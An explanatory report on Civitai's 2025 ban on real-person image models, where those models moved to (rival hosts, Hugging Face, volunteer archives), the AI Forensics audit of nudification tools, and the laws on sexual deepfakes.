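# Alternatives to Civitai: rival image-model hosts, archives of removed models, and the effect of the 2025 ban on real-person models

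## How image models are shared and what Civitai banned in 2025

Civitai is a website where people publish, download and run AI models that make pictures. It opened in November 2022 and became the largest site of its kind. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors by November 2024. Thousands of its models reproduced the faces of real people, mostly women, and some users used them to make deepfakes, synthetic images of an identifiable person that look authentic. Civitai tightened its rules on this material in April 2025 and banned models of real people altogether in late May.

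Other websites of this type, known as model hosts, carry the same kinds of file, and volunteers copied some of Civitai's models before they disappeared. It is therefore unclear whether the ban cut the supply of deepfake tools or mainly moved it to places with less moderation.

### What a host can and cannot take back

A base model is a general image generator that produces a picture from a typed description. Some companies keep their base models on their own servers, where they can filter the output. Others let anyone download their models and run them unsupervised on a home computer. Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion this way in 2022, and Black Forest Labs did the same with Flux in August 2024.

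A base model covers many subjects loosely. To make it reliably produce a single style, object or person, people add a small file called a LoRA (from "low-rank adaptation"). The base model contains large grids of numbers. LoRA training leaves each grid, W, unchanged and produces two thin grids, B and A. The software adds their product to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 stores only 16,000. The file is therefore easy to copy, but it does nothing without a base model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that LoRAs and similar small add-ons made up 94% of everything on Civitai in January 2025, and complete models about 4%.

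Most add-ons don't involve real people, and anime characters are the most common subject. A real-person model, usually a LoRA, is made to reproduce the likeness of an identifiable person. It isn't necessarily sexual; a satirist might want one of a head of state, for example. The concern is that people will use these models to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent.

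A host's control over how these files are used depends on where they run. A user can generate images through a web page on the host's own servers, in which case the host handles both the request and the picture, usually charges for the service, and can refuse. The user can also download the file and run it on their own computer without any further involvement from the host.

Civitai's older rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but allowed models that could make such pictures elsewhere. Emanuel Maiberg, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, had followed online groups devoted to NCII since 2023. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025), he described how members downloaded models from Civitai, made the images on their own machines or on rented servers, and posted them to porn sites, Telegram and social media.

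A host that bans a model can disable it in its own generator and block new downloads, but it can't delete copies that users have already downloaded. Wagner and Cetinic point out that copies downloaded from Civitai before the ban may remain on users' computers, pass through private channels or reappear on other sites. A ban on real-person models also leaves the open base models available, and a hobbyist with a decent home computer can use them to train a new real-person model.

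### How many real-person models there were

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the standard baseline. The researchers studied metadata (the names, tags, descriptions and download counts that hosts publish beside each file). For ethical reasons, they ran no models and made no images.

Their broad count covered only Civitai and included every model that its creator had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439 such models, with 14,908,183 downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Later writing repeats these figures as "nearly 35,000 models" and "almost 15 million downloads". Four in five of the models were LoRAs. Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than a thousand models carried tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The models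 came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had contributed exactly one, while a single account had contributed 975.

The team then looked more closely at Civitai and Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models. They searched both sites for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, dropped the ones hardly anyone used, and classified the remaining 15,349 by hand. A little over 2,000 were real-person models, and 96% of those depicted women. The well-known 96% figure therefore describes this hand-checked sample, not the full 35,000. The broader count showed a similar pattern, with women depicted in 97 of its 100 most-downloaded models.

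Civitai held 1,884 of the real-person models in the sample, about nine in ten, and Hugging Face held 197. Civitai also supplied two-thirds of the files examined, so the rates are a fairer comparison. Real-person models made up 18% of the Civitai files and just under 4% of those on Hugging Face. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the team looked only at LoRAs on Civitai, and real-person models are concentrated among LoRAs. The nine-in-ten figure applies only to these two sites, since the study did not cover Tensor.Art, SeaArt or the Chinese hosts.

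One collector may account for hundreds of the 15 million downloads, and a downloaded file may sit unused or produce thousands of pictures, so the figure doesn't measure how many people downloaded models or how many pictures they made. Metadata is also weak evidence of purpose. About 14.5% of the models in the broad count had the tag "sexy", but well under 1% had an openly explicit one. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that creators kept their labels tame to stay within the site's rules. This seems likely, especially given Maiberg's reporting, but it is an inference.

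The total looks solid. Wagner and Cetinic used a different marker, Civitai's flag for models of real people, and in January 2025 found 33,804 flagged add-ons, or 15% of all add-ons on the site. Both counts depend on Civitai's own labelling, so both could miss models of real people that the site did not label as such.

The number of real-person models on Civitai had risen above the Oxford count by the time of the ban. Creators added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone. Wagner and Cetinic later gave Maiberg a list of the removed models, and according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 real-person models after changing its policy. Five more months at December's pace would have brought the Oxford count to roughly 46,000, so 50,000 is about what one would expect. The 50,000 figure is also a better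 starting point than the Oxford count for measuring what the ban removed.

### April and May 2025

Civitai sells a virtual currency called Buzz, at 1,000 to the dollar. Users spend it on generating images, tipping creators and funding "bounties", paid requests for a particular model or image. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and confirmed 323 that asked for depictions of real people. Most customers need to pay for Buzz by card, which gave the payment companies power over the site.

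On 23 April 2025 Civitai announced a ban on depictions of incest, self-harm and a number of fetishes, as well as images of guns pointed at people and of hypnosis and similar states, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Real-person material could stay, but Civitai made it harder to find and stopped creators earning from it. They probably lost little income, since Hawkins and colleagues had estimated that all 34,439 celebrity models together received roughly $1,500 in tips over two years. Creators could also earn money on Civitai in other ways, but money does not seem to be the main reason people uploaded these models.

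The April rules did not satisfy the card processor. On 20 May, Civitai warned in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop service that Friday, and that users would then be unable to buy Buzz or start or renew a membership until a replacement was in place. The processor stopped service a day early and without warning, so card payments ended on 22 May. Most accounts give the planned date, 23 May.

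Civitai banned real-person models in its *Policy Update* (2025), also dated 22 May, though Maiberg's report dates the announcement to Friday the 23rd. The ban covered any model or image based on a real person, famous or private, "regardless of context or rating", including fan art of a film character if it showed the actor's face. Uploaders could still access their own files for a short period before removal. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might eventually allow some likeness models to return.

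Within days of the ban, Maiberg searched the site and found the models gone. He was less sure the ban would hold for people who are not famous, since an automated filter cannot recognise a stranger's face.

Civitai gave two reasons for the ban. One was that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be complete that week. Civitai was trying to attract a new processor because its old one was already leaving. In its notice of 20 May, it had already said that the April rules had to stay so that it could open talks with other processors. It also blamed the cut-off on payment companies' unease about AI sites that allow user-made sexual content, even when it is legal, and did not single out models of real people. A rival host, Tensor.Art, restricted both sexual and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment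 Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai gave the law as its other reason, citing the European Union's AI Act and the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump had signed on 19 May 2025.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. This includes a "digital forgery", which the Act defines as a computer-made intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

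The Act's other part applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry user-generated content. When a victim sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the duty took effect on 19 May 2026. By then the Federal Trade Commission had a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal part names digital forgeries separately, while the removal duty mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could conclude that platforms need not remove AI-made images, or that the duty covers them because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

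The Act does not cover models on either reading. A LoRA is a file of numbers and depicts nobody until someone uses it to generate an image. Training, hosting or downloading one is not an offence under the Act, and neither is making an image and keeping it private. The provision closest to covering the tools is a forfeiture clause, under which a person convicted of publishing can lose property used in the crime.

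The new law did not require Civitai's ban. Civitai removed models, which the law does not mention, and innocuous pictures, which it does not restrict, a year before the removal duty began. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the relevant provisions of the AI Act are about marking synthetic media so that people can identify it, so that law does not match the ban any better. A company may reasonably act ahead of laws it expects, and Civitai did say that rules were tightening in several countries at once. But the ban's breadth and one-week deadline match the payment partners' condition much better than they match either statute.

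### Three questions about the ban

People who argue over whether the ban worked are often answering different questions.

Fewer real-person models are clearly available on Civitai since the 2025 ban. Finding out whether the same is true of the web as a whole would require counting the files on every host, allowing for duplicates, and including both new models and old ones that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face and elsewhere.

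The number of models available doesn't measure how easy they are to find and use. Civitai gave each file a searchable page with sample pictures, and its built-in generator let users make images without installing anything. A bare copy on another site adds as much to a count of files as the original did, but it may be useless to someone who lacks the skill or patience to find it. In April, Civitai itself made real-person models harder to find but kept them available.

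For the people depicted, the most important question is whether less abusive imagery is being made. File counts are a poor measure of this, because one LoRA can produce any number of pictures, and a person who downloaded it in April still had it after the ban in May. The number of images could fall even if every deleted model survived somewhere, because casual users might give up once the models were harder to get. It might also barely change after tens of thousands of deletions if a small group of committed users makes most of the images. Hawkins and colleagues doubted that anyone could get good figures, because the hosts do not have them and people generate the images on private machines.

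## The alternative hosts, their rules and how they enforce them

Civitai and six rival hosts all have written rules restricting real-person likenesses or deepfakes, but their rules on sexual content differ a good deal. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the published policies of Civitai, Tensor.Art, SeaArt, Hugging Face, LiblibAI, Shakker and ModelScope. Two specialists read the policies independently and sorted the restrictions into categories, with close agreement. The last column of the table follows the paper's coding.

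| Host | Who runs it | What it offers | Main income | Rules on sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Private US company | Storage and on-site generation | Virtual currency, memberships | Restricts some explicit, fetish and coercive content |
| Tensor.Art | Private company | Storage and on-site generation | Credits, memberships | No general restriction recorded |
| SeaArt | Private company | Storage and on-site generation | Credits, memberships | Restricts all types |
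| Hugging Face | Private US company; Nvidia has agreed to buy it | Storage, plus tools that run in the browser | Subscriptions, business plans, computing | Restricts content involving minors; its own policy also bars sexual content made without consent |
| LiblibAI | Chinese start-up | Storage and on-site generation | Memberships | Restricts all types |
| Shakker | Sister site of LiblibAI | Storage and on-site generation | Memberships | No general restriction recorded |
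| ModelScope | Alibaba | Storage, plus tools that run in the browser | Supports Alibaba's cloud business | Restricts all types |

Tensor.Art and SeaArt work much as Civitai does. LiblibAI runs the same kind of business for users in China, and its sister site Shakker serves users abroad. The two have very different rules on sexual content, which suggests that the company writes its policies to suit the law and the customers in each market. Hugging Face and ModelScope are general repositories that also host language models and datasets, and image models are a small part of their collections.

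The comparison covers only what the policies contain. A blank in the coding means that the two readers found no clause on a subject. It doesn't mean that the host permits it, because some hosts have a blank even for sexual material involving minors. The shared restrictions on real people also differ in scope. Civitai's rule covers even innocent fan art of an actor, while Hugging Face's policy depends on consent.

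Since the rules on real people are so similar, enforcement matters more, and a few hosts' decisions can have a large effect. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI video comes disproportionately from a small number of models, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distribute most variants of those models.

### Tensor.Art after the Civitai ban

Tensor.Art was an obvious place to go in May 2025 because its "Civitai Import" feature let people easily transfer their models from Civitai. After Civitai banned real-person models and some types of sexual content, many of its users and creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, according to 404 Media, which did not give a number.

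Tensor.Art served as a refuge for about seven weeks. On Friday 11 July, it announced on the chat service Discord that it would "temporarily" restrict sexual content and content based on real celebrities, and would switch off the import feature. The changes were due within 72 hours. Tensor.Art asked creators to identify their safe-for-work models so that it would not hide them by mistake.

It said this was because credit card organisations and regulators in several countries had review requirements for high-risk content, which Tensor.Art had to meet to stay open and keep its creators earning. It also said the earlier controversy over real people had reached Tensor.Art "because of the 'Civitai import' feature". If that is accurate, the feature that attracted displaced Civitai users also brought Tensor.Art to the card companies' attention.

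Tensor.Art told its users "This is not the end" and promised to look for compliant ways to restore what it had hidden. In a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, it still restricts real-person likenesses, at least on paper, but has no general restriction on sexual content. The company either relaxed the July measures on sexual content or never wrote them into its published policy.

### Why payment pressure reaches some hosts and not others

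Two competing hosts, Civitai and Tensor.Art, both restricted real-person models within two months, citing card payments. This is decent evidence that payment companies can affect more than one host at a time. A national law binds a foreign site only if someone can enforce it there, but any site that wants to take cards has to satisfy a payment processor. People left Civitai for the most convenient alternative, which soon faced the same kind of demand.

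The evidence has an obvious weakness because it comes from the hosts, who have good reason to blame somebody else for an unpopular rule. Tensor.Art's notice also mentioned regulators, so card companies may not have been the only cause. Still, both sites gave up material that their users wanted, and it's hard to see why they would have done so voluntarily and at nearly the same time.

Payment pressure is also imprecise. Tensor.Art restricted lawful pornography along with celebrity models, and its notice did not distinguish between people who had agreed to be depicted and people who had not. Complying did not reliably help hosts either. 404 Media reported that when Tensor.Art made its announcement in July, Civitai had still not regained card payments or found a new processor. Other hosts could reasonably conclude that they would gain little by giving in early.

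Hugging Face is much less exposed to pressure from payment processors. The company sells individual subscriptions, team and enterprise plans, computing and storage, all listed in its site menu, and more than 200,000 companies use the platform, according to NVIDIA. A processor could still threaten to cut off card payments, but it would be disrupting a mainstream software business over a tiny fraction of its files. A cut-off also would not stop people from sharing real-person models on Hugging Face or any other free archive, because uploading and downloading public models there costs nothing.

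In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose that European law require payment providers, app stores, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. This would replace private pressure with a public rule that lawmakers could aim specifically at non-consensual material. Checks by payment providers alone would not reach hosts that take no payments, which is presumably one reason the proposal also covers the other companies.

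### How Hugging Face moderates

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content created "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. It seems to act mostly on individual files after someone complains, and not always consistently. In an early case, a co-founder removed a model that could imitate Chinese president Xi Jinping singing, partly citing the site's ban on impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models doing essentially the same for President Biden stayed up.

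Hugging Face has treated sexual deepfake models similarly. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded thousands of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face. That same month, the AI news site Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the company was hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes of senior American politicians. It added that most of the uploaders from the first investigation still appeared to have their accounts, though Hugging Face had taken down some or all of their content.

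Removing files while leaving the accounts open is a weak deterrent, since an uploader loses little and can try again. It also leaves much of the detection work to journalists and researchers. This is inadequate for a site as large as Hugging Face, which held more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces" in July 2026. Spaces are small web applications that let a visitor run a model in the browser, free and without installing anything.

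### The AI Forensics audit

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) is the most detailed outside check on any of these hosts, and its subject is Spaces. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published it on 28 July 2026. It describes three separate tests, which news reports have tended to treat as one.

The researchers first looked for safeguards in the code. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. It reviewed nearly 500, according to a letter that Senator Margaret Hassan sent to Hugging Face as the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% showed any sign of checking the finished picture, and none checked the user's request or uploaded photo. Most of those that checked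 the picture used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. A code review can miss safeguards trained into the image or video model itself, and the language model may have misread some of the programs.

The second test addressed that gap by trying the models directly. The researchers identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked first by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a short, plain request to undress the subject, and didn't try to get round refusals. Seven of the top nine complied. The sample is too small to give a rate for the whole platform, but it covers the tools a casual visitor would meet first. One request per model is also too few to show that the other two are safe.

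For the third test, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

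Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual tools, but this is less certain than it sounds. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. Someone who gets an error may well reword the request and try again, and people who want forbidden pictures may be more willing than others to try an unknown tool. The figure is good evidence that many people use such Spaces to seek abusive images, but not a reliable estimate of their share among all users.

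None of this measures what happened to Civitai's models. Most of the tools in the second test were presented as general image editors, WIRED reported, and none came from Civitai. Unlike a real-person LoRA, an image editor can alter a single photograph of anybody. Only 3.6% of the requests to the AI Forensics Spaces concerned recognisable people. Most of the requests appeared to concern private individuals, though the researchers could not tell how many of the people pictured were real. Civitai's ban mostly removed models of celebrities and online personalities, so it would have done little to protect most of the people in those photographs.

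### The reply from Hugging Face and what has changed

AI Forensics notified Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the report. Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's numerous questions about moderation, although some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine made contact. According to Hassan's letter of 30 July, which cites WIRED, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopt, and said it was working on the issue. According to the letter, the company also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

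AI Forensics disagrees with the second statement. It had recommended central filters on all the tools' inputs and outputs, as Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reported. But a Space can run almost any program its author writes, so there may be no single point at which the platform could install a filter.

A week later, the group's Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) described a different approach in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a system that tests Spaces from the outside. It submits a picture, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. They found that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a framework that lets a program operate them automatically. They admit that the method depends on an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and that it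 can't catch a tool that produces a celebrity's face without an uploaded photo.

Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different things. The prototype shows that Hugging Face could regularly test its most popular tools and take down those that fail, but it doesn't prove that the company could filter every request as it arrives. Regular testing would be much cheaper and would cover the tools that most visitors see. When AI Forensics ran the system in August, it still found several Spaces that could undress people in photographs.

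Politicians reacted quickly. France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). On 30 July, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was examining the findings. Hassan gave Hugging Face until 20 August to explain, among other things, how many such tools it had identified and removed.

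On 3 September, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep the platform open to models from every developer. It listed safety among the things its engineering could improve, but announced no change to the content rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he wanted to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, according to DW.

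There is little sign so far that the deal has affected moderation. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found the same unevenness with a different kind of harmful model. Hugging Face had removed one whose name openly advertised a prohibited use but kept others with similar marketing, and it did not answer questions about the difference. Nvidia may eventually be stricter, since it has far more business to lose in a dispute with regulators, but for now that is speculation.

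### What the law requires of hosts

The 48-hour removal duty in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, in force since 19 May 2026, applies only to pictures that hosts display, such as those users post to a public gallery, and it may not cover AI-made images at all. The person depicted also has to find the picture first. The duty does not cover the models themselves or editing tools that deliver their results privately to the user.

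According to Shultz and colleagues, Britain now also has a 48-hour rule, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The EU's strongest platform duties apply only to the largest services, but the researchers found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based elsewhere.

EU law now goes further than the American Act in regulating the tools themselves. The European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that it covers AI systems on the EU market that are designed to make non-consensual intimate content, and also systems without reasonable safeguards against making it. The safeguards part is important for hosts because a general image editor that isn't designed for abuse could plausibly still fall within the ban if it has no filter and undresses a stranger on request.

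It is less clear who would be responsible for it. A developer trains the model, another person writes the Space, and Hugging Face supplies the website and often the computing. Hassan asked the company to define these roles, and European regulators will need to define them too. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, argues that a ban aimed at apps will miss tools further upstream. Shultz and colleagues evidently share some of this worry, as they call for the rules to cover the misuse of downloadable models. A bare LoRA is even harder to fit into the ban because it does nothing on its own.

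Some American states are also targeting tools. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, which Elon Musk challenged in court. *nudification*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Moody on the technology policy blog Techdirt, covers the September 2026 ruling against Musk. The judge gave weight to the fact that Musk had waited almost three months to sue. Masnick considers the law unconstitutionally broad, partly because it doesn't require the image to be non-consensual. If it survives, a law written that way could cover far more of what model hosts offer than the federal Act does.

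On 2 December the Commission required Apple and Google to report on what they do against sexual deepfakes, according to Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026). This was the Commission's first publicly reported step after the EU ban took effect, and it concerned app stores.

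## Counts of copies on archives and other hosts

Civitai's users had a few weeks' notice that models might disappear. When the company first told them its payment processor was pressing for changes, several users started a project on Discord to save everything on the site. The work sped up in late May 2025, after Civitai announced the ban on real-person models. Volunteers downloaded files from Civitai, re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, and built a separate website to index the copies. That website has become the main archive site for image models.

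The Discord server had over 100 members by 27 May, according to Maiberg, and hundreds by July. Members had less time than they expected because Civitai made many models inaccessible soon after the announcement. One member said there "are many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". An archivist has little reason to exaggerate the project's failures, so the remark deserves some weight. But it covers only what the project lost, and Maiberg pointed out that the models' creators could still upload them elsewhere.

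### Re-uploads to Hugging Face

In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of Civitai's real-person models on Hugging Face. Its reporter checked Wagner and Cetinic's list of the models Civitai had deleted against the archivists' index, which linked to the copies. The vast majority of the copies depicted female celebrities, and two depicted Vladimir Putin.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after the report, Transformer found the models still online. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Transformer that the company's team was "always working on identifying" content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not say whether Hugging Face was searching for the models itself. By 24 July the company had removed some of the models on Transformer's list but left others, including a video model of an actress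 with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. A brief further search found many more models from the same uploaders.

Civitai's ban does not explain every real-person model on Hugging Face. One of the sexual models that Transformer found had been there for almost five months, since before Civitai changed its rules in April. But the re-uploads clearly added a great many. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 real-person models there in their sample from late 2024, although they searched by model name and would have missed many copies of this kind.

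Five thousand is about one in seven of the nearly 35,000 celebrity models in the Oxford team's broad count of Civitai. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Oxford count ended in December 2024 and relied on creators' tags, while 404 Media counted deleted models that could still be found through the archivists' index seven months later. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, and the reporter's search began from the list of those deletions, so about one in ten deleted models had a copy on Hugging Face that an outsider could find.

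The true share was probably higher, because volunteers were still uploading in July and the count left out other hosts and any copies missing from the index. The deletions also protected fewer people than the number of models suggests, since many people were the subject of more than one. Wagner and Cetinic could identify about 16,000 individuals behind the 33,804 real-person add-ons they found in January 2025. If the archivists saved one of the two or three models of an actress, users could still make pictures of her. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the copies would account for more than a tenth of earlier downloads, but nobody has measured this.

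### A count across eight hosts

The 404 Media count covers one host at one moment. Wang and colleagues studied harmful-use models on the main archive site and the seven hosts whose policies they had compared, using data up to 31 May 2026. A harmful-use model is one whose own description advertises something that major hosts prohibit or restrict.

The researchers searched each site for 99 keywords taken from the hosts' policies. After discarding datasets, language models and other material, they had 42,906 candidates. They then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to check each candidate's title, tags, description and sample pictures and keep only those that generated images from text, which left 28,948. GPT-5 then sorted these into 17 kinds of harmful use and a harmless group, placing 23,947 in at least one harmful group.

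Two experts checked random samples of 500 models at each GPT-5 stage. In the first stage, every model GPT-5 had accepted as an image generator was one, but it had missed about a tenth of the image generators in the sample. In the second, the experts agreed with 88% of the harmful-use labels GPT-5 had assigned, and it had assigned 94% of the labels they thought applied. In one error, GPT-5 mistook a warning against political manipulation for an offer to help with it.

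| Host | Harmful-use models found | Average downloads | Average likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 1,549 | 202 |
| Main archive site | 8,318 | 23,023 | Not recorded |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 117 | 13 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | 43 | 5 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 172 | 32 |
| Tensor.Art | 781 | 3 | 30 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | 699 | 15 |
| ModelScope | 20 | 581 | 8 |

Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model separately, and counted it again on every host that had a copy. They describe the total as a lower bound on the number of harmful-use models, which is fair as far as hidden or unlabelled models go, but the total is higher than the number of distinct models they found.

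Of the 23,947 models, about three-quarters offered sexual content, more than a third reproduced characters or other material that belonged to someone else, and only 935 (3.9%) depicted real people. The study is therefore mostly about pornography and fan art, and its findings apply only indirectly to the ban on real-person models.

The 935 is also a poor estimate of how many real-person models were online. Civitai had been removing them for a year by then. The keywords described prohibited uses, but the listing for a model of an actress may give only her name. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes failed to recognise the people named. 404 Media had found over five times as many real-person models on Hugging Face alone.

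### Removed models that are still available

The most direct evidence that models remain available after removal is a group of 997 harmful-use models that were no longer on Civitai but that people could still get through the main archive site. They made up 11.99% of the harmful-use models on the archive. Wang and colleagues call them banned, though creators may have deleted some of them. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the models depicted real people.

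The other 88% were still available on their original sites, so the archive's copies will matter only if those sites remove the models.

The proportion was much higher among models that people were actively sharing. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected the working model links that users posted on one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. Publishers had described 1,451 of the models as sexual, and about 60% of those were LoRAs of specific people. Of the sexual models, 98.7% were shared through a single archive, which the researchers chose not to name. Of all the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once.

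The gap between 12% and 63% probably comes from differences between the samples. Wang and colleagues searched for any advertised harmful use and mostly found material that Civitai still allowed. The 4chan users wanted sexual models of real people, which the big hosts now remove, so they needed an archive more.

Both studies started from models that were still available and traced their history, so neither could count a model that had vanished completely. Their percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a deleted model survives. Only the 404 Media comparison started from a list of deleted models, and it suggests that most of them had no copy in the public archive two months after the ban.

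### Where the archive keeps its files

The main archive site is an index with a page for each model and links to files on other hosts. Its volunteers store files mainly on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed the Hugging Face links for 2,099 of the archive's harmful-use models and found 3,820 different files, held by only 424 accounts. A year earlier, Transformer reported the same pattern on Civitai, where a few users appeared to have uploaded much of the celebrity material.

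The keyword search found only 621 harmful-use models on Hugging Face, but the archive's links led to several times as many files on the same site. The host-by-host counts are therefore unreliable for storage that its owners do not advertise.

The concentration makes Hugging Face a practical place to intervene. It has rules, staff and a reputation to protect, and it could review 424 accounts by hand in a few days. There is little point in complaining to the archive, which has no published content policy or takedown procedure. Wagner and Cetinic's list also included a digital fingerprint for each deleted file. Hugging Face could check the files it stores against such a list to find exact copies, without waiting for a journalist to send links. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share fingerprints of prohibited models for this purpose.

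Closing whole accounts would be less precise than removing individual files. Two of the collections held the same 9,982 files, only 365 of which Wang and colleagues had identified as harmful-use models. Deleting both collections would remove thousands of files that may be lawful, and if only one were deleted, the same files would still be available in the other. Removing files individually avoids both problems, but someone has to decide which models to remove.

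Removing the copies on Hugging Face would not shut down the archive, because Hugging Face holds copies of only about a quarter of the archive's harmful-use models. The archive's most common direct link is to the file on Civitai, which presumably stops working when Civitai deletes the file, and some links go to smaller hosts. Volunteers could also open new accounts. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that this kind of added difficulty reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it. Removing the copies would at least force the archivists to repeat their work.

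### The surge of 24 April 2025

Wang and colleagues report a sudden migration from Civitai to the main archive site. The number of harmful-use models grew more in April 2025 than in any other month, and 62% of those dated to that month were on the archive. Of these, 79% had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced stricter rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules influenced which platform creators chose.

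The real-person ban cannot have been the cause, because Civitai announced it a month later. 404 Media reported that the April rules had left real-person models on the site.

"Migration" is also a doubtful word for what happened, because copying a model to an archive doesn't remove it from Civitai or mean that its creator has left. Everything on the archive is a copy from somewhere else, and one person copying files in bulk could easily produce a spike on one day. If thousands of creators had separately decided to leave, their uploads would have been spread over days or weeks. The new rules may well have prompted the import, since archivists had just seen that Civitai was willing to delete models.

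Civitai's own numbers fit this explanation better. Its count of new harmful-use models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, whereas an exodus of creators should have produced a larger drop. However, Civitai announced the real-person ban late in May, so most of that month came before it. The researchers also worked from what was online a year later, so any models Civitai had deleted by then are missing from both months. The steady numbers are evidence against a mass departure in April, but they provide almost no evidence about real-person models.

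### How many models are copies

The study's best-known figure is that 40.76% of harmful-use models are "mirrored across hubs". This counts 9,760 models whose pages identify them as copies, most of them on the main archive site. All 8,318 models on that site are included because the archive's purpose is to copy models from other hosts. Without the archive, 1,442 of the remaining 15,629 models, or about 9%, are labelled as copies.

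But 9% has a problem too. Two-thirds of those 15,629 models are on Civitai, where most of the copies came from, and only three of the ordinary hosts label copies at all. On those three, the proportions vary widely:

- SeaArt labels 750 of its 806 harmful-use models as copies, all but one of them from Civitai.
- Tensor.Art labels 305 of 781, again nearly all from Civitai.
- LiblibAI labels 387 of 1,708, without naming the source.

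Together, labelled copies of Civitai models made up 44% of what the three hosts had, and counting unlabelled copies would raise that share. This is the most useful figure for judging whether rival hosts depend on Civitai's catalogue. SeaArt depends almost entirely on that catalogue.

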